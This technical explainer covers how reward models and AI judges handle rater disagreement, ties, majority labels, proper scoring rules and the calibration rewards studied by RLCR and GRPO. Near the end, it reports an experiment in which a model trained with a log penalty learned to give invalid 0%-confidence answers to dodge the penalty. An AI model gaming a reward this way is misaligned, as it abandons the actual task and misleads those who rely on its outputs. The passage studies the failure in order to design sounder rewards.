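| Raters diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters diverged strongly | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All test pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

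On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about contested pairs than about pairs on which the raters agreed. The 1.2-point difference means little with 178 contested pairs and 127 agreed ones, but a model that could detect disagreement would be much less confident about the contested pairs. On HelpSteer2, the model was less confident about them, but by only 2.9 points.

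Training on every vote made the models less confident overall. To estimate whether it also made their confidence more accurate, we can compare the average probability a model gave its choices with how often those choices matched an individual vote. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its choices an average probability of 76.2% and matched 66.3% of votes, so it was overconfident by about ten points. The model trained on all votes gave an average of 64.7% and matched 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the models were overconfident by about four points with majority labels and one point with all votes. The comparison is rough because ties complicate the count, but it suggests that majority labels inflate a reward model's confidence and that keeping all the votes removes most of the excess.

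Keeping the votes did not help the models distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. With all votes, the MultiPref model's confidence averaged 66.9% on agreed pairs and 66.3% on contested ones. Ideally it would be close to 100% when nobody dissents, 75% for a 3–1 vote and 50% for a 2–2 vote. The average on contested pairs is therefore reasonable, and the larger error is the low confidence on agreed pairs.

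The models did somewhat better with ties, probably because two responses that most raters call equal tend to be similar and so get similar scores. Contested pairs often contain responses that differ in obvious ways, such as a long answer and a short one. If a model has learned from other pairs that raters usually prefer the long answer, it will score the two far apart even when raters are divided on this pair.

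A small gap between a reward model's scores is not a sign that raters disagreed about a pair. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an agreed pair, where random guessing would give 50%. For the MultiPref models, the rate was 45.8% with majority labels and 43.8% with all votes. For the HelpSteer2 models, it was 48.2% and 48.9%. Two larger reward models from other developers, tested on MultiPref, scored 49.4% and 40.0%. All six figures are below 50%, so contested pairs tended, if anything, to have slightly larger gaps.

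AI judges behaved similarly. Given a standard judging prompt that allowed ties, a language model named a winner in 73.8% of the contested pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the pairs raters agreed on. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. In a separate test on vague requests, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while responses that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. This judge would therefore mark down an assistant that asks first, even though a company could reasonably want that behavior.

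### One score for a mixed population

Even when every vote is kept, a reward model gives each response a single score to represent all the raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how that score combines people's preferences. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had to apply. For example, an Anthropic dataset combines comparisons of responses' helpfulness with comparisons of their harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the criterion behind each vote.

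Let p(a, b) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response a to response b. The Borda count of a is the average of this probability over all the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over b of p(a, b).

The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and a candidate earns a point for each rival ranked below it. The theorem states that a Bradley–Terry model scores response a above response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any response any score, and a penalty that keeps the scores finite.

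Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts as many wins for each response as it actually received, apart from the effect of the penalty. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same rivals, so the response with more wins must end up with the higher score.

This can contradict a direct vote. Suppose six of ten raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 6–4, and B beats C by 10–0. Against the other two responses, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the model ranks B first. Fitted to these votes without a penalty, the formula predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A.

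If the developers first replace the votes on each comparison with the majority label, A wins both of its comparisons and the model ranks A first. So the same ten people and the same formula produce different winners, depending on whether the dataset keeps the individual votes. Keeping them helps the minority here, because four people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

However, this protection depends on which responses are compared and on raters answering honestly. Without C in the dataset, A wins by 6–4 under either method. A language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, and whoever chooses which ones raters compare can unintentionally change how some rank by including or leaving out others. If the six raters who favour A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this way of combining preferences gives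 raters incentives to misreport.

Neither method records how much a choice matters to someone. The same paper imagines a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each gains 1 point of benefit from the other content, while each of the remaining 20% gains 10 points from information about the grant. The grant information loses the vote 80–20, even though its average benefit across all users is 2 points, compared with 0.8 for the other content. With only two options, majority labels and the Borda count agree, so both go against the students who need the grant. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because each one records only which response a person prefers.

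Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters could report how much a response benefits them as a number, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average. But this works only if ten points mean the same to one person as to another, which is hard to establish. An average also hides disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the individual 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2, it scored the two responses in a pair 0.68 points apart when raters agreed and 0.69 points apart when they strongly disagreed.

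The theorem describes what happens to disagreement in training, but not how much raters disagree. Most earlier work on reward models for divided populations simulated disagreement using groups and preferences the researchers chose. The individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 added evidence from real raters, but three to five votes per pair are too few to estimate the split on any one pair precisely.

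### When a rater would accept either answer

The Borda count analysis treats a rater who is indifferent between two responses as half a vote for each, but real raters who have to choose may consistently lean one way. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects the labels developers use to test AI judges. They use *rating indeterminacy* to describe items for which one person may consider several answers reasonable because the rating criteria allow more than one interpretation. If the instructions demand a single answer, the votes don't show which other answers a rater considered reasonable.

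Suppose raters must mark two online comments as toxic or not toxic, and each comment gets 30% of votes for "toxic". The first is an ethnic joke, and all the raters are sure of their answer. The second is a sarcastic remark about a politician. Only 20% of raters are sure it is toxic, and 30% are sure it isn't. The other 50% think either answer is reasonable, and one in five of them picks "toxic" when forced to choose. If raters could have marked every answer they found reasonable, 30% would have marked "toxic" for the joke and 70% for the remark. A platform that wants moderators to review anything most people could reasonably call toxic should send them the remark and not the joke, but it can't distinguish the two using the forced-choice votes.

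A forced vote combines three things: the answers a rater would endorse after careful thought, any error in recognizing them, and the habit that decides between them when only one is allowed. In mathematical form,

observed votes = F × E × θ,

where θ lists the share of raters who would endorse each set of answers ("toxic" only, "not toxic" only, or both). The matrix E describes how often raters overlook a reasonable answer or accept a wrong one. The matrix F describes which answer they pick from the set they have in mind. For the sarcastic remark, with no errors, θ is 20%, 30% and 50%, and F sends a fifth of the undecided half to "toxic". Even without errors, nobody can work back from the votes to θ unless the task is specified so fully that only one answer is reasonable for each item.

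This affects the choice of judge. Suppose one AI judge accepts the same answers as people do but leans towards "toxic" when it has to choose one. It labels the sarcastic remark toxic and loses a point, because the majority label is "not toxic". A second judge accepts only "not toxic" and gains the point, although the first would serve the platform better. Across 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could endorse several answers. That is the largest gap they report, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

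A preference pair has the same problem. A reader may be happy with either of two wedding toasts and pick the rude one only because the form requires a choice. Releasing the individual votes would show where people disagree but not where a rater found both answers acceptable, because each vote records only the final choice. A project could ask a sample of its raters both to choose one answer and to mark every reasonable one, estimate how they choose when more than one seems reasonable, and use that estimate to correct the remaining votes. The correction would assume that all raters resolve such cases the same way on a given item, so it could fail if, say, people who are often targets of abuse lean towards "toxic" and everyone else leans the other way.

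## Ties and pairs that cannot be ranked

Many projects let raters call a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) converted human ratings of summaries into 8,000 comparisons, of which 14.7% were ties. The share was similar for experts and crowd workers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 30–40% of the votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets were draws. A dataset that stores only "A" or "B" cannot record ties, and the best way to handle them depends on what the raters meant.

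### What a tie can mean

When the request is to name a color of the rainbow, a rater may think "red" and "green" are equally good responses. A cook who needs one recipe for tonight may see that two recipes differ and be happy with either, or may find both useless. Two long answers may differ by less than a busy rater can notice. Sometimes a rater sees the differences clearly but can't weigh them against each other, as when one wedding toast is tender, the other is rude and funnier, and neither seems better.

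The vote is the same in all these cases. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two recipes can be zero whether both are excellent or both are useless.

Arena leaderboards borrow their rating method from chess, where a draw suggests that the players are about equally strong, so a draw between two models moves their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues examined what draws mean in practice by replaying the votes in order and predicting each result from the ratings up to that point. When the ratings ignored draws, accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to predict. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

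Draws depended more on the query. Tang and colleagues had a language model rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and objectivity, and found draws about 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Many arena draws therefore probably mean that both models got an easy question right. The most subjective queries produced fewer draws than average, possibly because people react more strongly to creative work. A low tie rate on poems doesn't show that poems are easy to rank, because each voter may have a clear favorite while voters disagree with each other.

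*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that voters called more ties when two models won about equally often against each other, with a median tie rate of 21.1% in the closest matchups. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between draws and the closeness of two models' ratings. The two studies measure closeness differently. A rating summarizes a model's results against all opponents, and two models with similar ratings may still have different strengths.

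### The small-improvement test

Value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things better or worse, has a test for cases like the two toasts. Ruth Chang explains it in her *Introduction* to the 1997 collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, using an example adapted from Joseph Raz. Suppose one career as a clarinetist is neither better nor worse than another as a lawyer, and the clarinetist's salary then rises by ten dollars. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would make the music career better, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. But it seems reasonable to deny that ten dollars makes the music career better than the law career. If so, the careers were not equally good.

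Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, traces the argument to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. He also quotes Raz's classic version from 1985–86, in which Raz called the possibility of a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability".

Suppose a rater can't choose between a tender toast, A, and a rude one, B. The rater may prefer A+, a version of A with one clumsy phrase repaired, to A and still be unable to choose between A+ and B. A single score per response can't represent this, because if A and B have the same score and A+ scores higher than A, then A+ must also score higher than B. A model trained on these scores would learn to favor tender toasts over rude ones because of one repaired phrase.

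A rater who misses small differences can produce the same pattern. Suppose the toasts deserve 50 points (A), 56 (B) and 62 (A+), and the rater notices only differences of more than 10 points. The rater will call B a tie with both A and A+, but prefer A+ to A. Improving B instead of A distinguishes the two explanations. A noticeably better version of B would deserve more than 66 points, so this rater would choose it over A. A rater who can't weigh tenderness against humor may remain undecided whichever toast improves. A project team could test its own ties by fixing a small fault in one response, then in the other, and asking the same raters again.

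Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Donald Regan objects that such comparisons are hard, so people are entitled to conclude only that they don't know which career is better. Chang answers with the example of a hiring committee that compares a metaphysician with a moral philosopher. After reading all their work and consulting experts, its members conclude that neither is more talented. She argues that such careful study can justify this conclusion, not just an admission that they don't know. Rabinowicz adds that "better" may be vague. If it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B, the test can't rule out that A and B are equal. Chang accepts that the two careers are not equal, but instead of concluding that they are incomparable, she proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

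If Regan is right, a stored label of "A" is a guess at a fact that the raters couldn't establish, and better evidence might correct it. If Chang is right, "A", "B" and "equal" are all wrong, and no evidence could change that.

### Discarding ties or forcing a choice

Developers often discard ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that Meta's developers left out pairs of similar responses at one stage of training Llama 3. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses and kept only those that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

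Discarding ties makes people appear to agree more. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, cites earlier research in which two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they didn't. Some of this increase is automatic, because people are more likely to agree by chance when there are two possible verdicts instead of three. Discarding ties also makes preferences look stronger. In one closely matched case in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the estimated margin was 0.133 without ties and 0.105 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side. Counting ties this way raised the number of votes needed to detect the preference 90% of the time from 186 to 300.

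Other projects offer no tie option, so raters have to choose. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate that if raters who see a tie choose at random, the learned gap between two responses' scores is smaller than the true gap. For example, if equally good responses would tie half the time, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77. The calculation assumes random choices. If raters lean one way, as Guerdan and colleagues allow, forcing a choice could make a habit look like a preference.

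### Two formulas with room for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) started from the idea that people can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a rater's impression of the difference between two responses varies around the true score gap, d, and the rater calls a tie when the impression falls within a threshold, α, of zero:

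P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(α − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(α + d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

Many authors write the threshold as ν = e^α. When ν is 1, there is no threshold and the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry, and when ν is 3, two equally good responses tie half the time.

Davidson (1970) started from a rule about choice instead. He wanted the odds of A beating B to depend only on their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, even when raters can call a tie. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities (the square root of their product), which makes ties most common when the responses are evenly matched. The result is

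P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z

P(tie) = 2ν / Z,

where Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν. A ν of 0 gives the Bradley–Terry formula, and a ν of 1 means that equally good responses tie half the time.

For the ten raters' 5–3–2 vote, the table shows the best-fitting score gap under six treatments.

| Treatment of the two ties | Score gap | Predicted votes for A, B and tie |
|---|---|---|
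| Half a vote for each side | 0.41 | 60%, 40%, no ties |
| Dropped | 0.51 | 62.5%, 37.5%, no ties |
| Rao–Kupper, ν fitted to these votes | 0.42 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Davidson, ν fitted to these votes | 0.51 | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν fixed at 3 | 0.66 | 39%, 15%, 46% |
| Davidson, ν fixed at 1 | 0.81 | 36%, 16%, 48% |

The same ten votes give gaps from 0.41 to 0.81. The two fitted versions reproduce the votes exactly but give different gaps, so the votes on this pair can't be used to determine which is right. Fixing ν at 1 in Davidson's model always doubles the half-vote gap. The model then predicts so many ties that it takes a larger difference in quality to explain A's lead of two votes.

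The choice can change how strongly the trained model favors A. In theory, RLHF multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, and a gap of 0.81 by about 3,300. Either way, training turns a 5–3–2 vote into a strong tendency to write A.

None of these treatments separates indifference from conflict. When ties count as half votes, A's share is 50% whether all ten raters call a tie or five strongly prefer A and five strongly prefer B. Both formulas give a gap of zero in each case when all pairs share the same ν, as they normally do. Dropping ties removes the first pair from the dataset and leaves the second with a gap of zero. Only separate counts of votes for A, votes for B and ties preserve the difference. It matters because either response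 disappoints half the people when they are split, whereas the choice hardly matters when all ten are indifferent.

### Preference optimization with ties

Chen and colleagues added both formulas to direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Their method widens the gap between two responses when one is preferred and pushes it towards zero when they tie. They fixed ν at 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson.

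They tested the method on translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each source sentence with a model and scored them against a human reference using an automatic metric. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they trained a model on all the available comparisons, then treated the pair with the smallest gap in that model's scores for each post as a tie.

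Ordinary direct preference optimization did worse when the researchers added the tied pairs and labeled the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner. This supports the common practice of discarding ties, at least for that method. With either of the new formulas, models trained with ties performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to their starting point.

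When two new translations were tied, models trained only on clear pairs usually still gave one of them a probability close to 100% of being preferred. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues classified pairs as clear or tied by the gap between a model's scores for the two responses. The model trained without ties correctly classified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones, while the Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 74.5% and 71.7%. A model trained without ties may therefore treat nearly every difference as important.

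The researchers inferred these ties from small differences on a single numerical scale rather than having human raters label them. This method suits responses of nearly equal quality but can't identify two responses that are good in different ways. Liu and colleagues also found a benefit from modeling ties, but their tie labels came from language models, and they name the lack of human-labeled ties as the main limitation of their work.

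### Several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models treat equally valid answers alike, using 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 9 points, "violet" 4 and "brown" 3. Both correct answers rank above the incorrect one, but red and violet are 5 points apart, while violet and brown are only 1 point apart. Training on these scores would push a language model toward "red" far more strongly than away from "brown".

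The reward model with the best overall result on the benchmark scored 81.2 out of 100 on this part, another leading model scored 90.6, and some models with good overall results scored below 70. So reward models can handle this kind of tie fairly well, but high accuracy elsewhere doesn't guarantee it. Malik and colleagues deliberately built the benchmark around correctness and avoided subjective preferences, so it doesn't test cases like the two toasts. Some later researchers leave the ties out. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses only 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases because the tied ones didn't fit its setup.

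### "Tie" as a third verdict

A developer could let an AI judge answer "A", "B" or "tie" and reward it with 1 if the answer matches a stored label, which can also be a tie, and 0 otherwise. The average reward for an answer is then the probability that it matches the label. Suppose five of ten raters vote "A", three vote "B" and two vote "tie". If the label is one of these votes drawn at random, the average reward is 0.5 for "A", 0.3 for "B" and 0.2 for "tie", so the judge does best by answering "A" every time. If the label is the most common vote, it is "A", and the two tie votes are discarded before training starts.

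Answering "tie" earns the highest expected reward only when "tie" is the most likely label. If A and B are equally likely, the probability of a tie must be above one third. That threshold rises, up to one half, as one response is more strongly favored over the other.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 stored labels are ties. If every pair had a 20% chance of a tie, a 45% chance of "A" and a 35% chance of "B", a judge maximizing its reward would never report a tie. If instead 80 of the ties were among 100 pairs that the judge could recognize as close, it would answer "tie" on those 100 pairs but still miss the other 120 ties, more than half of the total.

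The opposite can happen when draws are common. In a dataset like the arena datasets, with 35% draws and the rest split evenly between the two responses, a judge that couldn't tell the responses apart would get the highest expected reward by always answering "tie". It would give that answer less often as it learned to predict winners. In either case, its answer doesn't measure how many people would call the pair a tie.

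How often a judge declares a tie also depends on the format. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. When it compared two responses directly and could answer "tie", it almost always chose a winner. These choices reflected real differences in quality, so many of the identical scores had gone to responses of unequal quality.

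Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found a similar effect with coarser scales. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs on a five-point scale and 27.1% on a ten-point scale. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) instead defines a "tie" as the judge changing its preference when the two texts swapped places, which happened in about 24% to 45% of comparisons. These ties measure the judge's inconsistency, and the texts may differ considerably.

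A higher tie rate can therefore be an improvement or a fault. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes the two by using pairs of answers already known to be equal or unequal in quality. "Tie" is the right verdict when two answers differ only in how they present citations, but when one answer is moderately better, it means the judge missed the difference. A developer who wants to reward ties needs both kinds of pair, because a judge that always answered "tie" would get every pair of the first kind right.

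## What a right-or-wrong reward teaches a model about uncertainty

Of ten raters, five prefer response A, three prefer response B and two call it a tie. If the dataset drops the ties, A has five of the eight remaining votes, or 0.625. Suppose an AI judge compares the two responses and a program checks its verdict against the vote of one of those eight raters, drawn at random. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

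Language models sample their outputs, so the judge may answer "A" on some attempts and "B" on others. Call the probability that it answers "A" q. With probability 0.625 the drawn rater chose A, and the judge matches that vote if it answers "A". With probability 0.375 the rater chose B, and the judge matches if it answers "B". Its average reward is therefore

0.625q + 0.375(1 − q) = 0.375 + 0.25q.

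The average reward rises with q until q = 1, where the judge always answers "A" and earns 0.625. A judge that matched the vote by answering "A" on 62.5% of attempts would earn 0.531.

On average, an "A" verdict earns 0.25 more reward than a "B" verdict, so GRPO makes "A" more common until the judge almost never answers "B". With a vote of 51 to 49, the difference would be only 0.02 and training would move more slowly, but the best policy would still be to always answer "A", as it would be with a vote of 99 to 1.

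Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so the judge isn't trained on eight votes for the same two responses. It learns from many pairs that it treats as similar, and 0.625 is then the share of those pairs labeled in favor of the A-like response.

A judge can also express doubt by stating a confidence next to its verdict. The program reads only the letter, so "A, 60%" and "A, 99%" get the same 0/1 reward, and nothing in the reward keeps the stated confidence accurate.

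### Scores that favor an honest probability

Forecasters have long had rewards that do depend on the stated number. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Suppose the judge states a probability p that the drawn rater chose A. Two common rules impose these penalties:

Brier penalty = (1 − p)² if the rater chose A, and p² if the rater chose B

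Log penalty = −ln p if the rater chose A, and −ln(1 − p) if the rater chose B.

If s is the share of raters who chose A, the average Brier penalty works out as

s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s).

The judge's forecast p affects only (p − s)², which is zero when p equals the true share s. The remainder, s(1 − s), comes from the raters' disagreement. The average log penalty is also lowest when p = s. The table compares the three rewards for the divided vote.

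| Probability of A | Average 0/1 reward if the judge answers "A" this often | Average Brier penalty if the judge states this number | Average log penalty if the judge states this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 62.5% | 0.531 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| 80% | 0.575 | 0.265 | 0.743 |
| 100% | 0.625 | 0.375 | unlimited |

The 0/1 reward is highest in the bottom row, where both penalties are worst. But the penalties change little near the true share. Stating 50% instead of 62.5% raises the average Brier penalty by only 0.016, while the direction of a single vote can change the penalty by much more. A judge therefore needs many labels to distinguish an even split from a modest majority.

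### Single votes and majority labels

If each label is one person's vote, the labels across many similar pairs preserve how people split, but a 0/1 reward gives the judge no incentive to report that split. Majority labels from a large panel remove nearly all information about the split, and no scoring rule can recover it from them.

| Reward | Best output with one random vote per pair | Best output with the majority label of a large panel |
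|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | "A", with any stated confidence | "A", with any stated confidence |
| Brier or log score | "A, 62.5%" | "A, nearly 100%" |

The judge reports the split only when the developers keep individual votes and use a proper score. With majority labels, a proper score teaches the judge how likely the majority is to favor A, which depends on the size of the panel. If 62.5% of a population prefers A, the majority of a random panel favors A about 72% of the time with five raters and about 99.5% of the time with 101. Hiring more raters would therefore raise a well-trained judge's confidence from about 72% to 99.5%, even if nobody's opinion changed.

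Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) give a general theory of this effect in *How many labelers do you have?* They study a simplified case in which several labelers apply the same underlying rule with random noise. A model fitted to every label recovers the right probabilities, while one fitted to majority labels learns which answer is more likely but produces scores that are too large, by a factor roughly proportional to the square root of the number of labelers. Quadrupling a large panel therefore about doubles the gap between two scores. In the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the gap behind a 62.5% preference gives 73.5%, and doubling it again gives 88.5%.

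Majority labels also have an advantage in this theory. When the model's assumptions about labelers' behavior are wrong, extra labels per item stop improving the version fitted to every label, while the version fitted to majority labels keeps getting better at picking the more likely answer. A developer who needs only that answer may have good reason to aggregate the labels. But the basic model treats disagreement as noise around one shared rule, so it doesn't describe a population in which some readers want short answers and others want long ones.

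Human preference data support the contrast between majority labels and individual votes. Bradley–Terry training minimizes the log penalty, and Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on MultiPref were overconfident when the labels were majority votes but hardly overconfident when they were individual votes. An AI judge that reasons in words and learns through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

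### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

A developer who wants both a verdict and an honest probability can put both into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence p between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one,

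reward = c − (p − c)².

The first term is the usual 0/1 reward and the second is the Brier penalty. A correct answer stated with full confidence earns 1, and an incorrect one earns −1. At 50% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.75 and an incorrect one earns −0.25.

Combining the terms might seem risky, because a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and avoid the penalty entirely. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy does no such thing. If an answer has a true chance s of being correct, its average reward is

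s² − (p − s)².

Whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence p equals s, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then s², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

Under this reward, with one random rater from the divided vote as the checker, "A, 62.5%" earns 0.39 on average, "A, 100%" earns 0.25, and "B, 37.5%" earns 0.14. The judge still answers "A" every time, and only its stated confidence reflects the minority. A developer who uses the verdict and discards the confidence gets the same result as with the 0/1 reward.

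The proof requires a penalty with an upper limit. If the log penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an honest "A, 62.5%" earns 0.625 − 0.662, or about −0.04, on average. A blank answer with 0% confidence is certain to be wrong, so it incurs no penalty and earns 0, and the judge would do better by leaving the verdict blank. To prevent this, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at the same stated confidence p. For the Brier penalty that difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. For the log penalty it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

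Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. A model saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Trained with the log penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On real questions the log version didn't fail this way, although it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

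A judge restricted to "A" or "B" is safer than this example suggests. If it states honest probabilities, both verdicts have the same expected log penalty, so the more popular verdict always has the higher expected reward. The danger returns if the judge can give an invalid verdict without a further penalty.

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one of two tasks. One was HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require information from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The other was math problems with numerical answers. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

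| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model for HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (starting model for mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
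| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After RLVR on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error was 0.37, equal to its error rate, as it would be for a model that always stated 100% confidence. The model stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers, but the starting model was even worse calibrated on this task. Calibration error fell on the trained tasks because the model was right more often. On other tasks, accuracy rose much less and calibration error grew.

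The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the RLVR model had to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with each reward and found a larger loss of accuracy. RLCR cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.40 to 0.22, from 0.32 to 0.16 and from 0.35 to 0.29, but accuracy fell by 2.0, 0.6 and 7.4 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the best possible policy, because a limited training run may not reach that policy. Their own method, which adds penalties based on the model's confidence in its reasoning, lowered the calibration error further and lost less accuracy.

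Calibration is harder to train in long answers because each one contains many claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to attach a confidence to every factual claim in texts such as biographies. When they rewarded correctness and calibration together, the model drifted towards high confidence in everything as its claims became more accurate. Two sampled answers contain different claims, so the difference between their rewards mostly reflects the claims rather than whether the confidences were right. Liu and Wang therefore trained confidence in a separate stage, on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences.

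All of these experiments used mathematics or factual questions, so they don't show how well the same rewards would work on stored preferences.

### How the optimizer can undo a proper score

A proper score determines which output has the highest average reward, but the training algorithm still has to find that output. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that standard GRPO fails to find it because of a step that seems harmless, dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group of sampled answers.

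For each output in a group, GRPO computes an advantage, a number that determines whether training makes the output more or less likely. If output i has reward rᵢ, the standard formula is

advantage = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A simpler version leaves out the division:

advantage = rᵢ − group mean.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the vote is split, this affects the size of the training step but not its direction, because the rewards in a group of verdicts have the same spread whether the drawn vote is "A" or "B". With a graded score, the spread depends on which vote is drawn.

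Suppose the judge has become overconfident about the pair with a true share of 62.5%, and a group contains two forecasts for A, 75% and 85%. If the vote is "A", the Brier penalties are 0.0625 and 0.0225, so the 85% forecast is 0.02 better than the group's average. If the vote is "B", the penalties are 0.5625 and 0.7225, so the 85% forecast is 0.08 worse than the average. The standard deviation of the group's penalties is 0.02 when the vote is "A" and 0.08 when it is "B".

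| Advantage of the 85% forecast | Vote is "A" (62.5% of the time) | Vote is "B" (37.5% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.0175 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.25 |

Without the division, training correctly makes the 85% forecast less likely. The division shrinks the large penalty for a confident miss to the size of the small gain for a confident hit. Only the number of hits and misses then matters, and because there are more hits, training makes the forecast more likely. The average advantage of 0.25 equals the slope of the 0/1 reward, so in this example the division turns the proper score back into a right-or-wrong reward.

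The analysis by Bereket and Leskovec covers larger groups. If r(p, A) and r(p, B) are the rewards for forecast p under each vote, μ_A and μ_B the group's average rewards, and σ_A and σ_B the typical standard deviations, the average advantage is approximately

s × (r(p, A) − μ_A) / (σ_A + ε) + (1 − s) × (r(p, B) − μ_B) / (σ_B + ε).

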